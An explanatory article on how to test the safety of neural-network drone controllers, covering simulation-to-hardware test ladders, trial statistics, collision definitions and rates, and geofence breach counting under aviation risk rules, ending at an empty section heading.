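# Evaluating the safety of learned drone controllers: collision rates, geofence breaches and repeated trials

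## What is a learned drone controller, and what is a safety trial?

A learned drone controller is a neural network that steers a drone. Many times a second, it converts sensor readings, or an estimate of the drone's position and motion, into flight commands. Engineers usually train the network in simulation, either by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score) or by imitation of an expert, and call the trained network a policy. These policies have flown real drones through forest undergrowth and along racing lines, and have righted them after a fall.

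Engineers can rarely tell from a network's weights whether the drone it controls will hit a tree. They therefore judge its safety mostly by flying the drone, in simulation and in the real world, and counting failures. The main failures they count are collisions and breaches of the geofence, a virtual boundary the drone must not cross.

### The control chain

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, moves sideways by tilting, and it tilts by spinning some rotors faster than others. Software has to turn a destination into four motor speeds. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, does this in stages. Most of its drivers sample the inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, 1,000 times a second. An estimator combines the sensor readings to estimate the drone's state, which consists of its position, velocity and attitude (tilt and heading). A navigator, or planner, sets the next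 point to fly to and runs much more slowly. In the cascade of controllers that follows, the position controller compares the estimated position with the desired one and outputs an attitude and a thrust. Inner controllers then work out the rotation needed to reach that attitude, and a mixer divides the effort among the motors.

In the classical version, each controller is a short formula that multiplies the error and its rate of change by fixed gains. The complete position and attitude controller in *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) had only eight gains to tune, whereas the navigation network trained in *ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) had about 2.2 million parameters.

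Policies differ in how much of this chain they replace. The policy in *AirDreamer* (2026) replaces the planner and leaves the rest to a conventional velocity controller. The policy in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) works a level lower, commanding total thrust and rotation rates. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) replaced everything from the position controller down to the motors with a tiny network that takes 15 numbers as input and outputs four motor commands, though they still used classical control for takeoff and landing. PX4's *Neural Network Control* page now lists two experimental modules for flying with neural networks, one of them pre-trained to work on many different quadrotors.

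The choice of level affects how well a policy works outside its training simulator. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, trained ten policies of each type and flew them in a second simulator with more accurate aerodynamics and a 20-millisecond delay. On each of the four racing trajectories, at least one of the ten rotor-level policies crashed, while the policies that commanded thrust and rotation rates completed every trajectory. On the real drone, a communication delay of 60 milliseconds ruled out the rotor-level policies. Hegre and colleagues later avoided the communication link by running their network on the flight controller itself, where one pass takes about 93 microseconds.

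A collision rate therefore describes the whole stack. The same network with a slower radio link or a different attitude controller counts as a different system in a safety test.

### Training in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a simulated drone flies, a reward function scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Kaufmann and colleagues ran 50 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 50 million steps, with a penalty of 500 points for hitting the ground. At 50 commands a second, this is more than eleven days of flying, and the crashes damaged no real drones. Several newer studies use differentiable simulation, in which the computer uses the derivatives of the simulator's equations of motion to calculate directly how a small change in each network weight would alter the score. Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrotor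 Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, trained a navigation policy this way in several hours.

No simulator matches the real drone exactly, and the resulting difference in behaviour is called the sim-to-real gap. The common remedy is domain randomization, in which the training program draws new physical constants for every episode so that the network cannot rely on any single set. Kaufmann and colleagues varied mass and inertia by up to 30%. Lee and colleagues varied gravity because their drone needed a thrust command of about 1.15 g to hover, where the model predicted 1 g. This mismatch arose partly because the battery voltage drops in flight. A policy trained with fixed gravity commanded exactly 1 g and sank. The policy trained with random gravity raised its thrust to as much as 1.3 g, climbed to the set height and stayed there.

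### The test ladder

Researchers usually test a finished policy in steps that become more realistic and more expensive. Tan and colleagues used most of these steps to test a policy that has no camera and receives the obstacles' positions directly.

| Step | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 10,240 scenarios (64 obstacle layouts, 160 start-goal pairs each) | collisions in 0.44%, or about 45 |
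| Gazebo, a second simulator, with the PX4 autopilot in the loop | 100 | deepest intrusion into an obstacle 19 mm on average, 97 mm at worst |
| Indoor flight under motion capture | a tenth of the Gazebo cases | no intrusion |
| Indoor circuit around four cylinders | 12 legs | 11 clear, one intrusion of 8 cm |

The second simulator exposes policies that exploit quirks of the first. "In the loop" means the real autopilot code takes part. In what PX4 calls software-in-the-loop simulation, the flight code runs on an ordinary computer and controls a simulated vehicle. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the average deepest intrusion rose from 0.1 mm to 19 mm at this step, with no change to the policy.

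In *E2E-Fly*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) add another step before free flight. A real quadrotor flies in an empty room while wall cameras track it and a simulator feeds the policy images of virtual obstacles, so hitting one does no damage. They call this hardware-in-the-loop testing. PX4 uses the same phrase for a simulation with a real flight-controller board and no drone in the air, so it helps to check which meaning a paper uses.

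Some studies don't go beyond indoor flights. *GzDRL* (2026), for example, reports nine hardware flights under motion capture. Outdoors, the drone also has to estimate its own position, and experimenters can't control the light or wind.

The real flights had roughly a thousandth as many trials as the top of the table, and their scenarios were different. The 12-leg circuit had corridors as narrow as 1.01 m, while the training layouts kept obstacles at least 1.4 m apart. One intrusion in 12 legs therefore doesn't contradict 45 collisions in 10,240 scenarios, because the two results measure different things.

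### One trial, from scenario to log

A trial is one flight, real or simulated, from a defined start to a defined end, with a recorded outcome. Each trial begins with a scenario. In simulation, a random number generator draws the scenario's start, goal and obstacles, and a stored seed lets researchers draw the same ones again. For example, in the training episodes of *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), the drone starts 2 m before the gap, shifted by up to 1 m along each axis and turned by up to 40 degrees. The gap may be rotated by up to 45 degrees. The control delay is between 30 and 40 milliseconds and stays fixed for the whole episode, while the thrust is off by up to 10% at every time step.

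The policy then flies the drone until the trial ends. Azad and colleagues count the flight as a success if the drone comes within half a metre of the goal, a collision if it touches an obstacle or leaves the test area, and a timeout otherwise. All three outcomes belong in the results, because a drone can avoid collisions by staying near the start. In the study by Tan and colleagues, a comparison policy trained with a heavy fixed penalty for approaching obstacles collided in only 0.29% of scenarios, fewer than their own policy, but reached the goal in only 19.4%.

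A real drone's autopilot logs the sensor readings, estimated positions and motor commands, and the evaluator uses this log to reconstruct what happened. The evaluator should set the rules for doing so before the first flight, because observers can score the same trial differently. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot arm pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two of the three authors present scored the trial as a failure, and the third scored it as a success.

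### Why the outcome is random

Part of the randomness comes from which scenarios are drawn, since some are harder than others. The same scenario can also end differently when flown twice. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, simulated thousands of PX4 flights among obstacles and described borderline scenarios that pass in some runs and fail in others. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that even a simulator with a fixed seed may produce different results because of the physics computation, the image rendering, and several processes running at once. Training is also random, which is why Kaufmann and colleagues trained ten networks of each type.

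The true collision rate is the share of trials that would end in a collision in an endless series drawn in the same way. Researchers can fly only a few trials, so they report the observed rate. Suppose a policy collides in 10% of flights, and twenty laboratories fly it 20 times each. The expected number of collisions is two per laboratory, but typically only five or six laboratories will see exactly two. Two or three will see none and may well call the policy collision-free. Another two or three will see four or more and report a rate of at least 20%.

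More flights reduce this scatter but don't correct for a change in conditions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues measured 13 successes in 20 runs for one robot-arm policy. After someone rearranged the lab, the same policy on the same starting positions succeeded in 0 of 8 runs, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

### Confidence intervals, false positives and power

Suppose a coin lands heads in 14 of 20 tosses, or 70%. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, it contains the true rate 95% of the time. Here it runs from about 46% to 88%, so the coin could plausibly be fair or heavily biased towards heads.

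Suppose we decide in advance to call a coin biased if 20 tosses give 15 or more heads, or 5 or fewer. We would wrongly call a fair coin biased about 4% of the time. This is the false-positive rate, the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, we would detect the bias in only 42% of attempts. This is the power, the chance of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists. With 100 tosses and cutoffs of 61 or more heads, or 39 or fewer, the false-positive rate stays just under 4% and the power rises to 98%. For a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, however, the power is only about one in seven even with 100 tosses.

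In a drone comparison, a false positive means concluding that the new controller is safer than the baseline controller it is compared with when the two are equally safe. Low power means a real improvement or deterioration will probably go unnoticed. Neither problem can be detected from percentages alone. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two robot-arm policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 runs, and calculated an 11% probability that the lower-scoring policy was actually better. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, there would be hardly any doubt about which policy was better.

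### What a typical paper reports

The study by Lee and colleagues is a good example, and more open than most about its flights. Earlier policies kept the drone facing its goal and got stuck behind walls. Lee and colleagues trained theirs with a map of the shortest travel time to the goal from every point in the scene. This map is the "privileged information" in the paper's title. It shapes the reward during training, but the finished policy flies using a depth camera and an estimate of the drone's own motion. The policy outputs a thrust and a heading, and a classical attitude controller carries them out.

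In simulation, the policy succeeded in 86% of 1,350 trials across 11 environments that it had not met in training. Success meant reaching the target within a time limit without a collision. The remaining 14% includes both collisions and timeouts, so it is not a collision rate. (The margin over the baselines is 34% in the abstract and 36% in the text.) If the trials were independent, the sampling error on the 86% would be only about two percentage points either way. The choice of environments probably matters more. Every policy did badly in one of them, a maze-like mine, and a test set with three mines would have produced a different overall success rate.

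The hardware tests consisted of 20 flights, 15 in an outdoor arena and 5 among trees, at speeds of up to 4 m/s. The drone flew 589 m without a collision, and the flight durations listed in the paper add up to 295 seconds. A policy that crashes in one flight out of 20 on average would still have a 36% chance of completing 20 flights without a crash, and one that crashes in one out of ten would have a 12% chance. The results make it unlikely that the policy is very dangerous on courses like these, but 20 flights are too few to show whether it is mediocre or excellent.

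The 20 outdoor flights without a failure don't confirm the simulated failure rate of 14%. If each flight had carried that risk, the probability of 20 successes in a row would have been about 5%. More likely, the outdoor courses were easier than the simulated ones. The paper gives no rule for how the team chose the outdoor courses, and its flight table contains no baseline.

To get a baseline for their own policy, Azad and colleagues later trained another with the same reward. On their real obstacle course, it drifted sideways into a net and crashed. This flight cannot be added to the earlier 20 because the policy came from a different training run and flew a different course, and a single crash does not establish a rate.

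## What should count as a collision, and how should its rate be stated?

A drone that flies into a net and falls to the floor has clearly collided, but published definitions differ on whether to count one that brushes a twig and flies on, or one that passes 20 cm from a pillar. Researchers also state collision rates in different ways, such as per flight, per hour or per drone. Two papers that both report "5% collisions" may therefore describe controllers that differ greatly in safety.

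### Contact, closeness and damage

Simulation studies often count a collision when the drone comes closer to an obstacle than a set distance. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ScanDreamer*, set this distance at 0.3 m, measured horizontally. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AirPlayground*, a benchmark built from 3D scans of 94 real places, subtract a body radius of 0.12 m from the distance to the nearest surface and count a collision when nothing remains. (The UAV Testing Competition calls anything closer than 1.5 m unsafe.)

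The choice matters most in narrow gaps. Gao and colleagues test their drones on gaps as narrow as 1.0 m, where their rule requires the drone's centre to stay within a strip 40 cm wide. The 0.12 m rule would widen that strip to 76 cm, and some flights counted as collisions would become successes.

Crewed aviation uses a much larger distance. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), fewer than one in ten of these events is an actual collision, but counting them lets a simulator treat aircraft as points. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces the two distances to pilots' own estimates in about 4,500 near misses in 1968, and warns that using them for small drones can overstate the risk of collision.

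Contact does not always cause harm, either. *HoLoArm* (2026) tests whether a quadrotor with deformable arms can survive impacts and squeeze through gaps narrower than the drone. For such a vehicle, a contact needs to count as a failure only if it causes damage or a fall. In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) fly 47 g drones, and their simulated drones can bounce off an obstacle, recover and still reach the goal.

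If a flight continues after contact, evaluators have to decide whether three scrapes along one pillar count as one collision or three. For one of the planners that Chiu and colleagues tested, 95% of the drones reached the goal without a collision, yet there were 0.12 obstacle collisions per drone. Both figures can be right only if repeated contacts by some drones were counted separately. It is simpler to score each trial by its first contact and record any damage separately.

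### Three denominators, two rankings

Chiu and colleagues trained a single policy and copied it onto every drone in a group. In simulation, they compared it with two conventional planners, ES2 and HDSM, whose drones build maps and send each other their planned paths. They ran 50 randomized trials of each method with eight drones. In the harder scenario, Swap Goal, the drones' paths cross among pillars.

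The table shows each method's total collisions, with obstacles and other drones combined, as three different rates. The last column is approximate because flight time here is average distance divided by average speed.

| Method | Average speed | Collisions per 100 drone flights | Collisions per km | Collisions per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES2 | 0.86 m/s | 11.6 | 8.9 | 27 |
| LEARN | 0.53 m/s | 18.3 | 13.7 | 26 |
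| HDSM | 0.13 m/s | 27.3 | 18.3 | 8 |

Per flight and per kilometre, ES2 has the fewest collisions and HDSM the most. Per hour, HDSM has the fewest by a wide margin, and the other two are nearly tied. HDSM's hourly rate is low because its drones took nearly two minutes to fly a course that ES2's covered in about 15 seconds, without encountering any more pillars.

Collisions per trial is the natural measure when both controllers fly the same scenarios, but it depends on how long a trial is. If collisions happen at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of at least one in a flight of L kilometres is

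P = 1 − e^(−λL).

A policy that hits something in 5% of flights over a 15 m course would do so in about 20% of flights over a 64 m course with equally dense obstacles. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses both lengths, the shorter for real flights and the longer in simulation.

A rate per kilometre suits a delivery operator, who knows how far the fleet will fly. Air-traffic studies often use flight hours instead. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxis, reports losses of separation, near mid-air collisions and estimated collisions per flight hour. An hourly rate can look alarming when test flights are short. Lee and colleagues had no collisions in their 20 real flights, but one would have given a rate of 5% of flights, 1.7 per kilometre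 or 12 per flight hour.

Unlike these denominators, a rate per encounter reflects how often something was in the drone's way. In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026), the experimenters threw a ball at the drone, so each flight was one encounter. Aviation researchers also calculate a risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision when the avoidance system is used divided by the probability when it isn't. A ratio of 0.1 means the system prevents nine out of ten near mid-air collisions. In the air-taxi study the ratio is inverted, so a higher value is better.

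For a drone among fixed obstacles, a blind flight can provide the missing comparison. *FLYINGTRUST* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a simulated benchmark with 36 drone models, included a baseline that flies straight from start to goal and ignores every obstacle. In the narrow-gap scenes, a learned policy called NavRL succeeded no more often than this baseline, and two planners succeeded less often. The straight line was evidently clear in some of those scenes, so succeeding in them required no avoidance.

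For groups of drones, success can also be counted per drone or per run, and the choice can change which method ranks higher. In Swap Goal, 86.0% of ES2's drones reached their goals without a collision, compared with 84.3% of LEARN's. But all eight drones succeeded in 24 out of 50 runs with LEARN, compared with 22 with ES2. Neither difference is large enough to show which method is better.

LEARN succeeded in 48% of its runs and ES2 in 44%. If drones failed independently of one another, those shares would have been only about 26% and 30%, so failures must cluster in the same runs. One reason is that a collision between two drones makes both flights fail. With 24 drones on a simpler straight course, 88% of LEARN's drones succeeded but only 16% of its runs did. The owner of a warehouse fleet may care about the share of drones that succeed, and the organiser of a light show about the share of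 runs.

### Timeouts, exits and speed

A drone can keep its collision rate low by running out of time, as did the policy from Tan and colleagues that rarely reached the goal. Any other outcome that ends a trial also prevents later collisions, and statisticians call such outcomes competing risks. Gao and colleagues flew several policies through the same 1,560 simulated scenes and reported how the trials ended. The last column of the table shows collisions divided by arrivals.

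| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Timed out | Collisions per 100 arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanDreamer | 96.3% | 3.6% | 0.1% | 4 |
| AirDreamer, longest training | 63.0% | 23.1% | 12.9% | 37 |
| NavRL, as released | 33.8% | 11.3% | 54.5% | 33 |
| NavRL, retrained | 15.6% | 16.7% | 67.6% | 107 |

In the few remaining trials, the drone left the permitted range of heights. The retrained NavRL had a lower collision rate than AirDreamer, but it had more collisions than arrivals and hovered in place in 1,006 of its 1,055 timeouts. The released NavRL also collided in fewer than half as many trials as AirDreamer, but the two had similar numbers of collisions per arrival.

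Leaving the test area can distort a comparison in the same way. Zhang, Shang and colleagues tested policies in scenes not used in training. NavMorph had the lowest collision rate, 46.3%, but it also left the area in 31.2% of trials and reached the goal in only 22.5%. Another policy, OmniVLA, collided in 59.5% of trials, never left the area and reached the goal in 40.5%. Azad and colleagues count leaving the area as a collision. By that rule, NavMorph's collision rate would be 77.5%, and OmniVLA would be the safer of the two.

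Such comparisons are impossible when all failures share a single label. Li and colleagues record the same "failure" when a drone hits an obstacle, settles more than 2 m from the goal or finds no path within 90 seconds. NavRL succeeded in under 5% of their sudden-drop scenes, but that figure doesn't show how often it crashed and how often it only waited.

Software can also stall, as ES2 did when Chiu and colleagues increased the group to 24 drones. It could not begin to calculate paths, and its collision rate fell well below LEARN's.

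Evaluations should report speed alongside outcomes because a drone can also avoid collisions by flying slowly. Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained a policy that steers from depth images and added a safety filter, or shield, that corrects any command that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle. They compared it with other methods in 160 simulated flights at each target speed. At a target of 9 m/s, their policy succeeded in 56.9% of flights and DiffPhys, one of the other methods, in 51.3%. But DiffPhys flew at only about 3 m/s whatever the target, while the shielded policy averaged 7.6 m/s in its successful flights.

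In another of their simulated tests, the shielded policy succeeded in 88.75% of flights at 3 m/s and in all flights at 5 m/s. They suggest that the slower drone failed mostly by getting stuck, because it spent longer near obstacles that could trap it and the filter cancelled a larger part of its forward command. Counting every failure as a crash would therefore make flying faster look safer.

### How close, how fast and how hard

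A yes-or-no outcome gives the same score to a flight that misses a pillar by 2 cm and one that misses it by 2 m, while a graded measure gives them different scores.

**Clearance.** If d(t) is the distance from the drone's centre to the nearest obstacle at time t, and r is the drone's radius, then

c(t) = d(t) − r

and the clearance of the trial is the smallest value of c(t). In simulation, it can be negative, because a simulated drone can pass through a wall. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) contains an extreme case. The run that followed its planned path most accurately had a clearance of −1.4 m. The drone could not accelerate hard enough to swerve, so it stayed close to the path and flew through the obstacles.

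The average distance to obstacles over a flight is a poor substitute for the minimum. *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026) uses this average and treats higher values as safer. Suppose a drone spends 19.5 seconds 2 m from the nearest obstacle and half a second in contact with a wall. Its average distance is 1.95 m, more than twice that of a drone that stays 0.8 m from the nearest obstacle and never collides.

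Averaging over many trials has the same weakness. In the hardest test of *OmniRisk* (2026), with six obstacles moving at 10 m/s, the mean clearance was 0.46 m even though 16% of the flights failed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues compared two ways of training a policy to keep its distance and found average clearances of 0.92 m and 0.89 m. The success rates differed much more, at 92.5% and 87.1%.

Clearance also depends on the course. No drone can keep 1 m from both sides of a 1 m gap, so clearances are comparable only within the same scenario.

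**Time to collision.** This is the clearance divided by the closing speed, the speed at which the gap is shrinking:

TTC(t) = c(t) / v_c(t), while v_c(t) is positive.

With 20 cm left, a drone approaching at 0.5 m/s has 0.4 seconds before contact, and one approaching at 7 m/s has about 0.03 seconds. These times can be compared with the time a drone needs to dodge, which can be calculated with figures from the thrown-ball study. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 15 m/s² needs √(2 × 0.8 / 15), or about 0.33 seconds, to move 0.8 m, plus its reaction time.

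The drone in that study avoided the ball in all 59 real flights. Its collision count is therefore zero, even though in 12 of those flights it reacted too late to guarantee a miss if the ball had been heading straight for its centre.

Thresholds from crewed aviation don't suit cluttered spaces. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) uses a version of this measure with a limit of 35 seconds, more than twice the average length of the real flights by Lee and colleagues. The formula also assumes a constant closing speed, so a drone that brakes normally in front of a wall may briefly score badly. A drone flying parallel to a wall, 5 cm away, has no closing speed, so its time to collision is undefined.

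**Depth of incursion.** Here the evaluator chooses a safety margin m and measures how far the drone enters it, which is m minus the clearance of the trial, or zero if the drone stays out. To include duration, one can add up the relative depth over all time steps of length Δt:

I = Σ max(0, 1 − c(t)/m) · Δt.

*Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) uses an aviation version that also weights each moment by the time left before the aircraft meet. It treats totals below 2 as benign and totals above 10 as significant. The sum distinguishes a brief intrusion into the margin from a long one, but it can give very different flights the same score. With a margin of 1 m, ten seconds at 90 cm from a wall score the same as one second touching it. Reports should therefore give the maximum depth as well as the sum.

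**Impact speed** is the closing speed just before contact. It matters because impact energy grows with the square of speed. A 47 g drone at 0.5 m/s carries about 0.006 joules, and a 1 kg drone at 7 m/s carries about 25 joules, roughly 4,000 times as much.

Impact speed can only be measured in flights that collide, so its average can be misleading. If an improved controller avoids all the low-speed collisions it used to have but still has the same two high-speed ones, its average impact speed rises even though it has become safer. When there are few collisions, it is better to list the impact speed of each.

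### A yes-or-no headline or a graded one?

A collision rate is easy to understand, and it measures the event that people want to avoid. Graded measures such as clearance are easier to exploit, partly because engineers train policies on them. Lee and colleagues, for example, penalise both low clearance and speed towards the nearest obstacle during training. A high clearance score for such a policy may show only that the training met its target. A controller can also raise its clearance score by avoiding every narrow gap.

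Collision rates are hard to game only if the researchers fix the definition, time limit and courses in advance and publish the competing outcomes. Otherwise, a looser threshold for counting a collision or a drone that hovers instead of flying the course will improve the figure.

The best argument for graded measures is that real flights are few. Zhang, Lei and colleagues flew their shielded policy through four indoor courses at three target speeds, with ten flights for each combination. They report four failures in the 120 flights. One was at 5 m/s on the hardest course, and the other three were at 7 m/s on the two hardest courses, with one failure on one course and two on the other. In the other nine combinations, all ten flights succeeded. A policy that fails in one flight out of ten would achieve that about a third of the time. The minimum clearance and speed of each flight could show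 whether the drone had room to spare on the easier courses or came close to hitting something.

Comparing two controllers by near misses instead of collisions also assumes that the same share of each one's near misses become collisions. A precise controller may pass 10 cm from a pillar every time without touching it, while a clumsy one keeps an average distance of half a metre and occasionally crashes. Zhang, Shang and colleagues found some evidence that collisions are more common when clearance is smaller. In 180 simulated passes around obstacles, they compared each policy's predicted path with an expert's. When the policy planned to pass closer than the expert, the average minimum clearance was 5.2 cm and 16 of 43 passes ended in a collision. When it planned to pass wider, the average was 15.7 cm and 8 of 61 passes did. Part of this link is automatic, though, because every collision lowers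 the average clearance of its group.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend using both kinds of measure. Among other measures, they suggest a signed score for how far a run stayed from breaking a rule. For the rule "never come closer than half a metre", the score is the minimum clearance minus 0.5 m. The score is harder to interpret when a rule mixes quantities. One of their robot-arm examples combined a contact signal with a height in metres, and the scores clustered around 80 and around 0 only because the two signals had different scales.

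Collisions per trial should remain the main measure when two controllers fly the same scenarios. If neither controller has collided, a clear difference in minimum clearance is a good reason to fly more trials, but it doesn't show that one collides less often. Graded measures such as clearance also need different significance tests from collision counts.

### The minimum to report

- **The collision rule:** the distance or type of contact that counts, the drone's radius, and whether a trial ends at the first contact.
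- **All outcomes, as counts:** arrivals, collisions, timeouts, boundary exits and anything else, adding up to the number of trials. Percentages alone can conceal mistakes. The 87.1% success rate that Zhang, Lei and colleagues give for one training method, 87.08% in full, cannot come from the 160 trials they mention, because 139 successes would be 86.9% and 140 would be 87.5%.
- **Exposure:** total distance, total flight time and the speed actually flown, including in failed trials. Readers can then calculate rates per kilometre and per hour themselves.
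- **The closest moment of every trial:** the minimum clearance and the closing speed at that moment, with the worst trial shown as well as the median.
- **Every collision:** its impact speed, what the drone hit and what broke.
- **For groups of drones:** results per drone and per run.

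## How should geofence breaches be counted?

A drone usually hits nothing when it crosses a geofence, so evaluators can identify the breach only from the record of the drone's positions. The count therefore depends on how they read that record. Aviation regulators distinguish several boundaries around a flight, and crossing one can be far more serious than crossing another.

### The nested volumes

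JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, sets out a method for assessing drone flights in its *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The method divides the surroundings of a flight into nested zones. In normal operation the drone stays inside the planned flight area, called the flight geography. A contingency volume surrounds the flight geography, and the two together make up the operational volume. The ground risk buffer is the area on the ground around the operational volume, where a drone that has left that volume should come down. The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer, and the operator has no approval to fly there.

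| Zone the drone leaves | What it means | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Abnormal situation, with the operation still under control | Bring the drone back, or stop the flight safely |
| Operational volume | Loss of control | Start emergency procedures immediately |
| Ground risk buffer | The drone may crash in the adjacent area | Limit the harm, for example by calling the emergency services |

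A flyaway is a loss of control in which the flight ends outside the operational volume. Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, uses the word only for drones that also go beyond the ground risk buffer. JARUS also counts crashes and unplanned terminations inside the operational volume as loss of control, so a loss of control can occur without a breach.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains how wide the zones should be. In EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), the example for a multirotor gives the contingency volume a width of

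S = 3 m + 3 m + 1 m + v·t + v² / (2g·tan θ).

The three fixed distances allow for errors in satellite positioning, position holding and the map. The term v·t is the distance the drone covers before anyone reacts, and the last term is its braking distance when it tilts by the angle θ. At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of one second and a tilt of 45 degrees, the width is 22.1 m, including 5.1 m for braking. At 20 m/s it would be about 47 m.

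Under the simplest rule, the ground risk buffer is about as wide as the operational volume is high, which is 114 m in EASA's example. If the operator instead calculates how far the drone would travel while falling with its motors off, the buffer shrinks to 49 m.

Exits from the flight geography and exits from the operational volume need separate counts. A drone 2 m outside the flight geography has used a small part of the margin meant for such deviations, while a drone 2 m outside the operational volume has none of that margin left.

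### A counting rule

The evaluator should settle six points before the first flight:

1. Choose the boundary, including the reference for altitude. ArduPilot's *Fences* page, from another open-source autopilot, lists four references: sea level, the home point, the estimator's origin and the terrain. Over ground 30 m higher than home, a drone 100 m above home is only 70 m above the terrain. It breaches an 80 m ceiling by one reference and respects it by another.
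2. Use the drone's true position, or the best independent measurement of it. In simulation the simulator supplies it. In real flights it can come from motion capture or a separate, more accurate satellite receiver.
3. Decide whether the drone's centre or its outermost rotor tip must stay inside.
4. Start a breach at the first position outside. Require several positions in a row only if the measurements contain isolated errors.
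5. End the breach only when the drone has returned a set distance inside, so that wobbling on the line doesn't produce a new breach each time.
6. If the flight ends outside, count the breach and mark it as unfinished.

The autopilot's breach log is a poor substitute for this procedure. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* page describes settings for how many successive positions outside the fence trigger a violation and whether those positions come from the estimator or directly from the GPS receiver. An experimental setting triggers the fence when the autopilot predicts a breach. Each of these settings can change the logged count for the same flight.

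Sensor failures make the log even less reliable. According to ArduPilot's *Cylindrical Fence* page, if a multirotor loses its GPS lock and this triggers the estimator's failsafe, the fence is disabled, or the drone lands if it is flying autonomously. A drifting drone could then leave the area without a logged breach. The log can also contain false breaches, because ArduPilot treats the altitude fence as breached, wherever the drone is, if the autopilot can't determine its altitude relative to the chosen reference.

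### One breach or nine

Here is an invented log of a drone flying along a fence in gusty wind, with one position per second. Positive numbers are metres outside the fence and negative numbers are metres inside.

| Seconds | Distance from the fence (m) |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | −4.0, −1.2, +0.2, −0.3, +0.4 |
| 5–9 | −0.2, +0.3, −0.4, +0.6, +1.5 |
| 10–14 | +2.4, +1.8, +0.5, −0.1, +0.3 |
| 15–19 | −0.5, +0.2, −0.3, +0.4, −0.2 |
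| 20–24 | +0.1, −0.6, +0.2, −1.4, −3.2 |

| Counting rule | Breaches |
|---|---|
| Every crossing from inside to outside | 9 |
| At least three positions outside in a row | 1 |
| New breach only after a return of at least 1 m inside | 1 |
| Every crossing, but with only one position every five seconds | 2 |
| Every crossing, with estimated positions 3 m too far inside | 0 |
| Every crossing, with estimated positions 3 m too far outside | 1 |

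The last two rows use an error equal to EASA's standard allowance for satellite positioning. An error this large can hide the breach completely or turn it into a single breach lasting more than 20 seconds.

An example status message in ArduPilot's documentation shows 15 breaches in a single flight. Without the drone's positions, a reader can't tell whether it left the area on 15 separate occasions or wobbled back and forth across the fence during one pass along it.

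Both rules that give one breach remove the wobble, but the three-position rule can also miss fast excursions. With positions recorded once a second, a drone flying at 10 m/s could in principle go nearly 15 m past the fence and return with only two recorded positions outside. The return-distance rule counts any excursion that appears in the log. The return distance has to be larger than the measurement error, so a few centimetres may be enough with motion capture, while ordinary GPS needs several metres. If the distance is too large, the rule counts separate departures as one.

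### What to measure

Suppose two controllers each make 20 flights inside a flight geography with EASA's 22 m contingency volume around it. The results are again invented.

| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with a breach | 6 | 1 |
| Breaches in total | 14 | 1 |
| Total time outside | 40 s | 25 s |
| Greatest excursion | 0.8 m | 180 m |
| Flights ended by a failsafe | 0 | 1 |

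Controller B does better on the first three measures, but only its drone left the operational volume, and it also flew past the ground risk buffer. Controller A handles the edge poorly, but its drone used less than a twentieth of the contingency margin.

The best main measure is the number of flights with at least one breach, reported separately for each boundary. Each flight then contributes one yes-or-no result per boundary, as with collisions per trial. The total number of breaches gives extra weight to flights that wobble back and forth across a boundary, and 14 breaches in six flights are not 14 independent pieces of evidence.

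Time outside the geofence is biased in a different way, because a fast drone can cross a forbidden area in a few seconds and a failsafe that cuts the motors shortens the excursion. The greatest distance outside shows whether the margins were wide enough, but it comes from a single flight and tends to grow with the number of flights, so it is only comparable between controllers that flew the same routes the same number of times.

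A failsafe (an automatic emergency action such as landing or returning home) can end a flight because of a real breach, a predicted breach or a sensor error. Like a timeout, a failsafe is a competing outcome, and the report should give the reason for each one.

A drone's route affects its breach count as much as obstacle density affects its collision count. A drone that never comes within 50 m of the fence will almost certainly stay inside, whichever controller it uses. Containment tests need goals near the boundary, wind towards it or commands that lead across it.

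### Containment scores from ground vehicles

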